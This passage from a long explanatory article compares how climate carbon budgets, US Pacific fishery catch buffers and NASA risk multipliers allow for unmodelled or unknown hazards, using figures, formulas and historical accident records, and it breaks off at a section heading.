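| Sixth Assessment, from 2020, 50% chance | 511 | 11 | 2% | 1.02 |
| Forster and colleagues, from 2026, 50% chance | 137 | 7 | 5% | 1.05 |

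A fixed deduction becomes a larger share of the budget as the budget shrinks. If people emit 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 580 billion tonnes falls to 370 billion after five years and 160 billion after ten. A deduction of 100 billion is 17% of the budget at first, then 27%, then 63%. During the twelfth year, it equals the whole remaining budget. A fixed deduction makes physical sense because the amount of carbon that permafrost releases depends on how warm the planet gets, not on how much of the budget is left.

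The Sixth Assessment's deduction gets smaller as the planet approaches the limit, because it depends on how much further warming is left. As a share of the remaining budget, it still rose from 2% to 5% between 2020 and 2026. The remaining warming fell by about 40%, but the budget fell by almost three-quarters because recent emissions and warming from other causes also reduce it.

The choice between the two forms now matters a great deal, because subtracting the 2018 figure from the 2026 budget would leave 37 billion tonnes, less than a year of emissions, instead of 130 billion.

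### An error range wider than the estimate

The range of ±97 around 26 runs from −71 to 123 billion tonnes per degree. A negative value would mean that the missing processes slow warming on balance and leave people more CO2 to emit. So scientists aren't sure whether accounting for these processes would reduce the budget or increase it. If ±97 is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of an increase is about 40%.

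Subtracting 26 billion tonnes per degree therefore corrects the central estimate but adds hardly any protection. Similarly, if a water regulator subtracts only a model's average error, the river is still about as likely to fail its standard as to meet it. On the same assumption about the range, covering the missing feedbacks with 90% confidence would require deducting about 150 billion tonnes per degree. For the 0.26°C that remained in the latest calculation, the deduction would be 39 billion tonnes instead of 7 billion, or 28% of the budget instead of 5%.

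A central estimate may also be small because the missing processes have large effects that mostly offset each other, in which case a modest error in the estimate of one effect could change the total considerably.

None of this justifies dropping the term, because leaving it out amounts to an estimate of zero, and the evidence slightly favours 26 over zero. But the deduction should not be treated as a safety margin just because it makes the budget smaller.

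The budget has a separate margin for uncertainty about how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes. Forster and colleagues give 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C, 80 billion for a 67% chance and 30 billion for an 83% chance. These percentages don't account for uncertainty about feedbacks, which is about ±25 billion tonnes for the remaining 0.26°C, nearly as much as the whole budget for an 83% chance. When Forster and colleagues include the other uncertainties too, the budget for a high chance of staying under a low temperature limit becomes negative, so past emissions may already have committed the world to exceeding that limit.

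### Why the budget shrank faster than people spent it

People emitted about 250 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2025, so the Sixth Assessment's budget of 500 billion should have left about 250 billion. Forster and colleagues found that only 130 billion remained. The budget shrank by the other 120 billion because scientists revised their estimates.

The largest reduction was about 100 billion tonnes and came from aerosols, fine particles in polluted air that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Updated models gave aerosols a larger cooling effect, so cleaning up the air will reveal more warming than scientists had expected. Newer emission scenarios removed about 10 billion tonnes, and higher estimates of warming to date removed a few tens of billions.

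The Sixth Assessment's feedback deduction of 11 billion tonnes was far too small to cover these changes, and scientists had not intended it to. Covering them would have taken a reserve of 48% of the 250 billion tonnes that people expected to have left. Aerosols were in the calculation from the start, so the changes did not come from an unknown hazard. Errors in processes already in the calculation reduced the budget by about eleven times the amount set aside for those left out. Any government that had already promised its share of the 250 billion tonnes to industry would have to decide whose allocation to cut.

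Revisions can also enlarge a budget. The IPCC's 2018 budget was about 300 billion tonnes larger than its previous one because of changes in method. Someone who had subtracted 100 billion from the 2018 figure would have expected about 396 billion tonnes to remain in 2020, about 100 billion less than the Sixth Assessment gave. Among current estimates, Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists 170 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C, 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues give. The gap is nearly six times their feedback deduction.

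### Known but unmodelled, and unknown

The IPCC defines the deduction as covering processes missing from the models that scientists use to estimate warming per tonne and warming after emissions stop. These can include processes that scientists know well. In a draft of its 2018 report, the IPCC (2018) noted that the simple climate models behind its emission scenarios left out permafrost, although one had an optional permafrost module.

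In the 2018 report, missing processes fell into three groups:

| What scientists know | Examples | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| They can estimate the effect outside the main models | CO2 and methane from thawing permafrost, methane from wetlands | A stated deduction |
| They can name the process but lack a usable number | A different climate response if emissions overshoot the budget and people later remove the excess CO2, feedbacks after 2100 | A warning or lower stated confidence |
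| Nobody has described the process | None possible | None |

The draft also named several feedbacks that had no separate figure in the evidence for the 100 billion tonnes. These included fires, ozone damage to plants, and nutrient shortages that limit how much carbon plants can absorb.

Further research can move a process from one group to another. According to the climate campaign 50x30, scientists once thought that deep permafrost carbon would stay frozen for many centuries, but have since recognised that lakes and collapsing hillsides can expose it abruptly. With abrupt thaw included, 50x30 estimates permafrost emissions by 2100 at the equivalent of 150 to 200 billion tonnes of CO2, even if warming stops at 1.5°C. That figure includes methane, so it can't be subtracted directly from a CO2 budget, and a campaign's undated summary is weak evidence for its size. The example still shows how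 a newly recognised mechanism can raise the estimate for a feedback that was already on the list.

Starting the calculation from measured warming gives some protection against processes that have already begun. Forster and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that wetlands released 6–7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, mostly because of rising temperatures. Standard counts of human emissions leave this methane out, but measured warming includes the warming it has already caused. The same would be true of a feedback that nobody had noticed, just as samples from a lake include pollution from a landfill that is already leaking.

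Past measurements can't cover a feedback that begins or speeds up at a higher temperature. Wildfires are a possible example. Forster and colleagues report that methane and nitrous oxide from fires in 2024 had the warming effect of about 1 billion tonnes of CO2, compared with an average of 0.8 billion over the previous decade. Their budget accounts for recent fire emissions, but one extreme year can't show how much fires will grow as the planet warms.

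Moving permafrost into the main models would shrink the deduction without changing the number of undiscovered feedbacks, so the fall from 100 billion tonnes to 7 billion is no evidence that scientists have found nearly everything. The 10% reduction that MacDougall and colleagues found is some evidence of how much earlier budgets had missed, but it comes from a single model and concerns a process scientists already knew about.

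## Setting a buffer from the spread of past assessments: US fisheries

Revisions to the carbon budget since 2020 were far larger than the amount scientists had subtracted for missing processes. US fishery managers use revisions to past estimates to decide how large a reserve should be. On the West Coast, scientists have assessed many fish stocks (populations managed as one unit) several times. The more those assessments disagree, the further managers set the catch below the estimated maximum.

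### From the overfishing limit to the catch target

In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main law on fishing in US ocean waters, to require annual catch limits for the stocks that eight regional councils manage. The federal standard, which appears in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *National Standard 1* (2017), requires councils to prevent overfishing while achieving the "optimum yield". An unnecessarily large reserve therefore works against a legal requirement, in addition to its economic cost.

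The guidelines under the Act use four figures, each normally no higher than the one before:

- The *overfishing limit* is the catch that results from fishing the current stock at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable catch in the long run.
- The *acceptable biological catch* is lower, in case scientists have overestimated the overfishing limit.
- The *annual catch limit* can't exceed the acceptable biological catch. A council may set it lower to rebuild a depleted stock, or for economic or ecological reasons.
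- The *annual catch target* is an optional figure below the annual catch limit. It allows for imperfect control of the catch, such as boats that report their landings late, and in some fisheries boats must repay any excess over the limit in a later year.

The gap between the first two figures covers scientific uncertainty, and the gap between the last two covers imperfect control.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Preferred 2021 and 2022 Harvest Specifications* (2020) gives the 2021 limits for yelloweye rockfish, a stock the council was rebuilding. The overfishing limit was 97 tonnes, the acceptable biological catch was 83 and the annual catch limit was 50. Scientific uncertainty accounted for 14 of the 47 tonnes held back, and the rebuilding plan for the other 33. For many other stocks, the scientific buffer is the only reduction, because the council typically sets the annual catch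 limit equal to the acceptable biological catch, according to its *Groundfish Management Team Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019).

### The Pacific council's formula

The Pacific council first chooses P*, the probability it will accept that the catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. Its scientific committee then sets σ, the typical error in the estimated limit on a logarithmic scale. The two numbers give the catch:

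acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

Here z is the point on a standard normal curve with a probability of P* below it. It is −0.126 for a P* of 0.45 and −0.253 for a P* of 0.40. With σ at 0.36 and P* at 0.40, the catch is exp(0.36 × −0.253), or 91.3%, of the overfishing limit, so the buffer is 8.7%.

The council adopted one set of σ values for the 2011–12 catch limits, and its scientists recommended larger ones in 2019:

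| Data on the stock | Original σ | Buffer at P* 0.45 | Buffer at P* 0.40 | σ from 2019 | Buffer at P* 0.45 | Buffer at P* 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.36 | 4.4% | 8.7% | 0.50 | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 8.7% | 16.7% | 1.00 | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Poor | 1.44 | 16.6% | 30.6% | 2.00 | 22.2% | 39.8% |

On the common scale, these buffers cover an underestimation factor K between 1.05 and 1.66. They are small because a P* of 0.45 means a target of only 55% confidence. A 10% margin gives about the same confidence for a very poorly understood river.

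The choice of P* also limits how much σ can matter. The CCIEA Team (2024), a group that studies the ocean ecosystem off the West Coast, calculated buffers for many combinations of the two. For a data-rich stock in 2025, the buffer was 6.5% at a P* of 0.45 and 30.4% at 0.25, the lowest P* that any regional council uses. Tripling σ from 0.5 to 1.5 at a P* of 0.45 raised the buffer only to 18.3%. A P* of 0.5 would give no buffer, however uncertain the assessment, but the CCIEA Team notes that the Act doesn't allow this and that the Pacific groundfish plan caps P* at 0.45.

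### Measuring disagreement between assessments

A stock assessment's estimate of its own error assumes that the model's structure is right. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) instead compared successive assessments of the same stock. Different teams had changed the model's structure, the data and the assumed values for quantities such as natural mortality, so the differences between their results reflected errors that can't be estimated from a single model.

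Suppose three assessments estimate that a stock weighed 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes in 1995. On a natural-log scale, the lowest and highest are each 0.22 from the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.22. Ralston and colleagues calculated such deviations for up to 20 years of each stock's history, using 81 assessments of 17 stocks. They pooled all the deviations and got a standard deviation (σ) of 0.358, which they rounded to 0.36.

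That is equivalent to a coefficient of variation of 37%, about twice the average of 18% that the latest assessments reported for their own estimates. The three assessments of shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, disagreed more than those of any other stock, with a σ of 0.92, yet the latest one reported an error of only 9%, tied for the smallest of any stock. Most of the change between assessments came from new information on which sizes of fish were being caught. Even for Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, fifteen assessments put the 1985 spawning biomass at anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

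The council could use this method only for well-studied stocks, and scientists had assessed fewer than 30% of the roughly 90 species in the groundfish plan. For stocks with less data, the scientific committee reasoned that uncertainty must be at least as high, and it doubled or quadrupled σ. The committee assumed these multipliers rather than measuring them.

Other councils have used simpler fallbacks. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) includes a default of fishing at 75% of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, for stocks whose overfishing limit has no probability distribution. Like the 10% margin in water pollution, this default has no stated level of confidence.

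### Why scientists raised the baseline

Ralston and colleagues called their figure a lower bound because they had measured only disagreement about past stock size. A catch limit applies to the future and depends on the sustainable fishing rate, which scientists also have to estimate.

Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*, first repeated the old method with newer assessments, which raised σ only to 0.389. They then compared the future overfishing limits projected from each assessment, which gave a σ of 0.533, or 0.485 when they allowed for random variation in the number of young fish.

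Those projections ran for 25 years, whereas managers use an assessment soon after scientists finish it. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *SSC Groundfish and Coastal Pelagic Species Subcommittees’ Report on the Steepness Prior* (2019), reviewers asked for one-year projections instead. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) gives the result as 0.439. Only seven species had suitable assessments, and by the old method these species had a lower σ than the full set, 0.342 compared with 0.389. The committee therefore scaled the result up:

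0.439 × 0.389 ÷ 0.342 = 0.50

It kept the old practice of doubling and quadrupling σ for stocks with less data. The reviewers had also asked for measurements from six species with moderate data, so that scientists could check the doubling.

The committee also made σ grow as an assessment ages. Suppose scientists estimate that a stock weighs 1,000 tonnes and can sustain a catch of 10% a year, so the council allows 94 tonnes. If the stock really weighs 700 tonnes, boats are taking 13% of it. The stock falls further below the forecast each year, and the council keeps setting limits from the forecast. Chantel Wetzel, a fisheries scientist at a federal research centre, simulated this error for West Coast stocks by applying catches calculated for a larger stock to a smaller one. From her results, the committee derived this rule for stocks with rich or moderate data:

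σ in year n after the assessment = baseline σ × (1 + 0.075 × (n − 1))

After ten years, the buffer for a data-rich stock at a P* of 0.45 grows from 6.1% to 10.0%. The simulation assumed that boats catch everything the council allows, which overstates the problem for some species. Leaving out Dover sole and chilipepper rockfish, whose catches had been consistently low, made little difference to the result.

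In 2021, the buffer for yelloweye rockfish was 14.4%, based on a 2017 assessment and the council's P* of 0.40. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *2025 and 2026 Groundfish Harvest Specifications Under Default Harvest Control Rules* (2023) lists a buffer of 17.6% for 2025, still with the 2017 assessment. Unlike most reserves, this one grows as knowledge goes out of date, which gives fishers a reason to support new surveys.

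The 2019 changes reduced the allowable catch most for stocks with little data. The larger baseline cut it by about 2% for a data-rich stock at a P* of 0.45 and by 13% for a data-poor stock at 0.40. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on the New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), the fishery's advisory panel asked the council to consider phasing in the new values.

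### Keeping the policy choice separate

This method is useful partly because scientists choose σ and the council chooses P*. Ralston and colleagues describe the choice of σ as purely technical and the choice of P* as a policy decision. When the committee raised σ in 2019, anyone could calculate how much of the new buffer came from the science. To cancel the change for a stock with a P* of 0.40, the council would have had to openly accept a higher probability of overfishing.

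The separation is less clean for data-poor stocks, because choosing to quadruple σ is partly a decision about how cautious to be.

P* can also look safer than it is, because an assessment that overestimates a stock will probably do so every year until scientists replace it. If boats catch the full amount allowed, a P* of 0.45 therefore means close to a 45% chance of overfishing for several years in a row. That risk may be acceptable for a fast-growing stock with frequent assessments, but it is harder to defend for a fish that takes decades to recover.

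### Have the buffers been large enough?

There seems to be no published count of how often stocks with these buffers later proved overfished, which would be the obvious test. Such a count would also be difficult to interpret. *Overfishing* means catching too much in a given year, and P* is the probability of that. A stock is *overfished* when it has become badly depleted, which may result from catches long before the buffer existed. In 2011, the first year of the buffers, the council set the catch limit for yelloweye at 42% of the overfishing limit because the stock was already depleted. The stock's 4% scientific buffer had no effect on that limit, so its later condition is little evidence of whether 4% was enough.

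A better test would compare each year's acceptable biological catch with a later estimate of the overfishing limit for the same year. If σ is right, a P* of 0.45 means that about 45% of those catches should turn out too high. With 17 independent stocks, that would be about 8, but anything from 4 to 11 would be unsurprising. If the true probability were 60%, the expected number would be about 10, so the test could easily miss the difference. Adding more years would help only a little, because one bad assessment affects several years. The later estimates could also be wrong.

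The studies behind the buffers measure how much assessments disagree, which is an indirect substitute for this test. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* also compares assessments of the same stock, to find a minimum buffer. Such comparisons can show that a buffer is too small to cover past disagreements between assessments, but not that it is large enough.

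### Errors that every assessment shares

Since σ measures how far each estimate is from the average, an error that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change it. If every assessment of a stock were 25% too high, σ would be the same as if they were correct on average.

Suppose scientists estimate an overfishing limit of 100 tonnes, with a σ of 0.5, and the council chooses a P* of 0.45. The allowable catch is 94 tonnes. If a shared error means the estimate should have been 80 tonnes, the probability of overfishing is about 63%. Reducing that probability to 45% would require a catch of 75 tonnes, a buffer of 25% instead of 6%.

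Shared errors are likely because successive assessments of a stock reuse much of the same data, as Ralston and colleagues acknowledge, and most West Coast assessments use the same modelling software. If scientists standardised their methods further, σ could fall without any improvement in accuracy. A shared error increases σ only after someone corrects it, as happened with shortspine thornyhead. So σ is more useful than the error an assessment reports for itself because it includes some past surprises, but it includes only those that scientists have already found.

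An unforeseen change in the ocean is missing for a similar reason. Ralston and colleagues left out the effects of climate and of interactions between species because they would be difficult to quantify. The CCIEA Team has proposed adjusting σ when conditions outside the model look good or bad for a stock. Scientists would rate ocean conditions, the data and the model's fit as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. When the team applied this to the 2023 sablefish assessment, it rated ocean conditions neutral, and the data and the model's fit unfavourable. At the time, scientists knew that an El Niño was building but not how it would affect the ecosystem.

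The proposal would have a modest effect at the usual P*. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 would reduce the 2025 catch from 93.5% to 90.4% of the overfishing limit, and good conditions could increase the catch. The proposal would also cover only changes that somebody has thought to monitor.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring American Seafood Competitiveness", to increase catches and reduce regulation. Mother Jones' *Trump Administration’s New Priorities Put Profits Ahead of Marine Conservation* (2026) reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which oversees federal fisheries, then wrote to all eight councils, telling them to reassess their plans and consider removing species that "no longer require conservation and management". It also told three councils to remove or reduce marine protected areas.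 In September 2026 NOAA Fisheries announced further actions in *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (2026). Eco-Business' *Looser US fishing rules could put vital ecosystems at risk* describes them as 34 priorities for loosening restrictions.

The buffer rules appear unchanged so far. The latest revision of the national guidelines seems to be the one in the Federal Register (2016), and the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) still includes a prescribed buffer.

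The Act requires annual catch limits only for stocks that a council manages. If a council removes a species from its plan, the species can lose its federal buffer even if P* and σ stay the same. Reducing protected areas could also weaken protection against unknown hazards, because an area closed to fishing protects the fish inside it even if every assessment has overestimated the stock.

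## Setting a multiplier from past surprises: the Space Shuttle and other new systems

Fishery scientists can compare several assessments of the same stock, but a new spacecraft has no earlier assessments or track record. NASA's analysts therefore looked at how much risk models had underestimated the danger of earlier systems, and proposed multiplying a new system's calculated risk by a similar factor, K, which is the true risk divided by the risk from listed hazards. Their main case was the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews.

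### The Shuttle's early risk, seen from 2011

By the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA had a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that took account of both accidents. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) picked flights at which an accident or a redesign had changed the vehicle, put the design features of the time back into this model, and recalculated the chance of losing the crew and vehicle. The estimated chance was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 near the end of the programme.

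Benjamin and colleagues set the retrospective figures beside estimates that analysts had made while the Shuttle was flying:

| Date | Analysis | Estimated chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, covering the propulsion and three orbiter systems | 1 in 131 |
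| 1998 | An unpublished analysis that did not integrate the vehicle's elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs after the *Columbia* accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Some people inside NASA were even more confident than Wiggins. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have expected about one loss in 270 years of daily launches. NASA told the public in 1981 that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

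The estimates did not improve steadily. The 1998 risk figure was lower than the 1995 one, but the 1998 analysis treated the vehicle's elements separately. Five years later, foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter, an interaction between elements that destroyed *Columbia*.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is only partly convincing, since Weatherwax's 1983 estimate was within a factor of about three or four of the real risk.

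### One in nine or one in twelve

News reports gave a slightly different figure for the first flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cited a February 2011 *Florida Today* story that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, noted that NASA had not yet released the full study. That September, Hamlin presented the paper with the 1 in 12 figure.

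Ejection seats probably explain the difference. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, mentions that the first four flights carried two astronauts with ejection seats, and quotes accident scenarios from Hamlin's paper in which the seats "fail to save the crew". The chart that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce from Hamlin's paper marks the fifth flight as a separate milestone, whereas the newspaper grouped the first nine together. If the 1 in 9 figure gave no credit for the seats, the fall to 1 in 12 would mean that they saved the crew in about a quarter of accidents. No source confirms this explanation, but the gap between the two figures is much smaller than the gap between either and 1 in 1,000.

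The flight record is a weak check on these numbers. At the reported odds, NASA should have expected two to three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one or none was about 25%, so the result is unremarkable. But exactly one loss is about twice as likely at a constant risk of 1 in 35 as at the reported odds. The record is strong evidence against 1 in 1,000, because the chance of one loss would then be about 2%. It can't show that Weatherwax was wrong, so the case for 1 in 10 depends on the model, not the accident count.

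### Taking the lessons of the accidents back out

Hamlin's retrospective figures estimate the true risk. To get K, Benjamin and colleagues also needed the risk that a competent analyst would have calculated before the accidents. They started from Hamlin's accident scenarios for the first flight and changed the probabilities of the two that the accidents had revealed. Using values from the modern model, they set debris strikes during ascent to about 1 in 940 and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket booster to about 1 in 1,500. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, which makes K about 3.5 for the first flight.

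They then repeated the exercise across the fleet's history. Just before flight 25, the *Challenger* flight, the true risk was about 5 times what a detailed PRA would have predicted. Before flight 87, in 1997, K was about 3. NASA had redesigned the boosters by then, so most of the remaining gap presumably came from foam. The second figure depends largely on one accident.

Using modern probabilities for the two scenarios is debatable, because they describe a vehicle that NASA had already fixed. Nobody knows what probabilities an analyst in 1981 would have assigned. Leaving both scenarios out would barely change K for the first flight, to 3.7, but giving each a 1 in 100 chance would reduce it to about 2.

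The reconstructed estimate also assumes that the analyst would have got everything else right, because it uses 30 years of knowledge about engines, seals and human error and leaves out only the lessons of two accidents. Its result of 1 in 42 is close to Weatherwax's 1 in 35, so it is not an absurd estimate of what good analysis could have achieved. But anyone who had relied on Wiggins' 1 in 1,000 would have needed a K of more than 80.

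The method wrongly counts surprises that caused no accident as known risks. In September 1981, after the Shuttle had flown once, astronauts were practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four primary flight computers froze. Orr, who worked on the software, traces the failure to a flaw that had been on board during the first flight. Only an unlikely sequence of engine failures could trigger it, and NASA corrected it without loss of life. The flaw was strictly an unknown hazard. Analysts later added flight software to the risk model, where it accounts for a 1 in 600 chance of disaster on the first flight, and the method treats that risk as something a 1981 analyst would have known. Counting it as unknown instead raises K from about 3.5 to 3.7.

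Hamlin, Canga and colleagues also report, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, that tests of the wing panels after the *Columbia* accident would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris if NASA had not introduced inspection, repair and rescue. Changing the debris and booster scenarios leaves that finding in the "known" risk. Any hazard that nobody had found by the Shuttle's retirement is missing from both estimates. In these respects K is a lower bound, like the fisheries measure that includes only errors scientists have already found.

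### A factor made of underappreciated hazards

Engineers had listed both the O-rings and the foam as hazards before either caused a fatal accident. So the Shuttle's K of 5 measures how badly NASA underestimated two hazards it knew about, and includes almost nothing for hazards it had never listed. Benjamin and colleagues say this too, arguing that testing had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight and that much of the technology was mature, with a launch vehicle based largely on the Titan rocket.

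Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, instead use *Columbia* as an example of an "unknown unknown", because the foam hit the wing with a force outside the range of NASA's models. That would be fair if the list of hazards were narrow, with an entry for "foam strike within the tested range". But the accident investigators faulted a known weakness in a tool for predicting damage from debris, and engineers already had a scenario whose probability they could have raised, which would have been impossible if the scenario had been missing.

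A reserve of 80% of the target would have covered the underestimate of the early Shuttle's risk, but better study of the O-rings and the foam could have corrected most of that underestimate.

### Launchers and reactors

Rockets have failed often enough to provide a larger sample. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Those with at least five launches failed in 21 of their first 75 attempts, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches, the failure rate was about 7%.

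That fourfold difference is not itself K, because rockets also become more reliable as engineers reduce risks they already understand. To separate the two effects, Benjamin and colleagues looked at three early programmes in more detail:

| Launcher | Early total risk ÷ early known risk (K) | Early known risk ÷ mature risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz (Soviet Union) | about 10 | 2.0 |
| Atlas (US) | about 3 | 1.6 |
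| Delta (US) | about 1 | 1.7 |

Their explanation is that the Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure, while Delta's engineers inherited the Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had failed. Thor had lost 5 of its first 10 flights, so Delta's good start relied on lessons from those earlier failures.

The split between known and unknown risk is much less certain here than for the Shuttle. Nobody carried out a PRA for most of these programmes, so the known risk appears to have been inferred from later flights. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas, and acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates. All three programmes began by 1960, when rocket engineers were still learning the basics.

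More recent work supports the general pattern. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely find that new launchers have failed far more often in early flights than PRAs predicted. They attribute the difference to PRAs describing a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many early faults. They propose estimating the risk of the first flights directly from the history of other launchers, which avoids deciding how much of the early risk was unknown.

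Nuclear reactors provide a more relevant test for missing hazards. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern PRA, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is 4 times the predicted rate.

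Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, inadequate control room instruments, which the study had not included, helped turn a fault into a core melt. Chernobyl's operators made errors outside the scope of existing analyses. If only Fukushima came from a listed hazard, the accident rate from listed hazards was one per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. On this count, missing hazards tripled the risk, and this multiplier, unlike the Shuttle figure, measures omissions.

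If the prediction had been right, the chance of at least three accidents by 2012 would have been about 4%, so the study probably underestimated the risk. But with so few accidents, the true ratio of actual to predicted risk could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 12 because of statistical uncertainty alone. The comparison also applies a prediction for US reactors to the whole world, including a Soviet design, and counts Fukushima once although it involved three core melts. Counting each melt separately would raise the ratio from 4 to nearly 7.

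The upper figure of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Ending the count there tends to exaggerate the rate, because it leaves out the long stretch without accidents that followed. The remaining 11,000 or so reactor-years had one accident, which is slightly less than twice the predicted rate. The fall could reflect learning, but with so few accidents it could also be luck.

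Benjamin and colleagues also make looser comparisons with commercial equipment, where early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate, and with Army systems, where they were up to 6 times. They assume that better technology accounts for a factor of 2, as they had found for the Shuttle, and obtain K of about 6 and 3. They also cite a method for analysing human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes 5 times as likely. This supports the idea that rushed programmes are more dangerous, but it is little help in estimating how many accident scenarios an analyst will miss.

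### NASA's margin table

Benjamin and colleagues used this evidence to suggest margins for a system that has not yet flown. The table below gives each margin both as K − 1 (the surprise risk divided by the known risk) and as a reserve fraction, r.

| K − 1 | r | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | At least 125 cycles of operation by the same or an equivalent system, with positive signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
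| about 1 | 50% | At most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| about 2 | 67% | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and cost and schedule at least equal to safety, or significant time pressure but safety first and inclusive management | Atlas' first 75 flights; the Shuttle's, if the changes after *Columbia* had been in place |
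| about 4 | 80% | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, a tendency to hierarchical management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| up to 9 | 90% | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz's first 75 flights |

"New technology" here includes existing technology combined or enlarged beyond what engineers understand, and tightly coupled systems, in which a failure in one part spreads quickly to others.

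Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew of a new capsule, and analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 350 from known hazards. The capsule uses new technology, and the programme is under significant time pressure. If managers put safety first and listen to their engineers, the multiplier K is 3, and the estimated total risk is 3/350, or about 1 in 117, which is within the limit. If cost has equal priority and management is hierarchical, K is 5, and the estimated total rises to 5/350, or 1 in 70, which is over the limit. The known risk would then have to be no more than 1 in 500 for the capsule to be acceptable.

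It makes sense for the verdict to depend on the organisation, since the hardware was not the only reason NASA misjudged the foam. But managers have an interest in describing their own culture as inclusive and safety-minded, because moving up one row costs much less than redesigning a capsule. Someone outside the programme would therefore have to choose the row.

There is also little evidence for the individual rows. Four launch programmes can't show whether time pressure, priorities, management or new technology matters most, because several of these varied together. One entry is for a hypothetical Shuttle programme. Delta is cited for the margin of about 1 for careful programmes, although the analysis of Delta found almost no surprise risk at its first flight. The extra margin may be prudent, but Delta's record doesn't support it.

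### When fixing a known hazard earns too much credit

The table assumes that surprise risk is proportional to known risk, which stops being true when engineers fix one specific scenario.

In the failing capsule, the known risk is 1 in 350 and the surprise risk is estimated at four times that, or about 1.14 in 100. Suppose engineers replace one valve and reduce the known risk to 1 in 500. Using the table, the estimated surprise risk falls to 0.8 in 100, and the capsule exactly meets the total limit of 1 in 100. But if the new valve does nothing about unlisted hazards, the surprise risk is still 1.14 in 100. That alone exceeds the limit, so more fixes of this kind could not make the capsule safe enough.

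Dezfuli and colleagues say a programme can get back within its limit by reducing the known risk, or by making provisions that reduce the surprise risk and so justify a smaller margin. For the capsule, only a measure with broad effects would work, such as more testing in flight conditions or a better escape system.

The result also depends on which risk estimate is multiplied. Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying their factors to a limited-scope PRA, which in the Shuttle's case would understate the risk. Their fitted curve puts the Shuttle's known risk before flight 87 at about 1 in 77, so a K of 3 implies a true risk of about 1 in 26. Multiplying the incomplete 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 by the same factor would give 1 in 78, only a third as high.

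### How quickly the surprises run out

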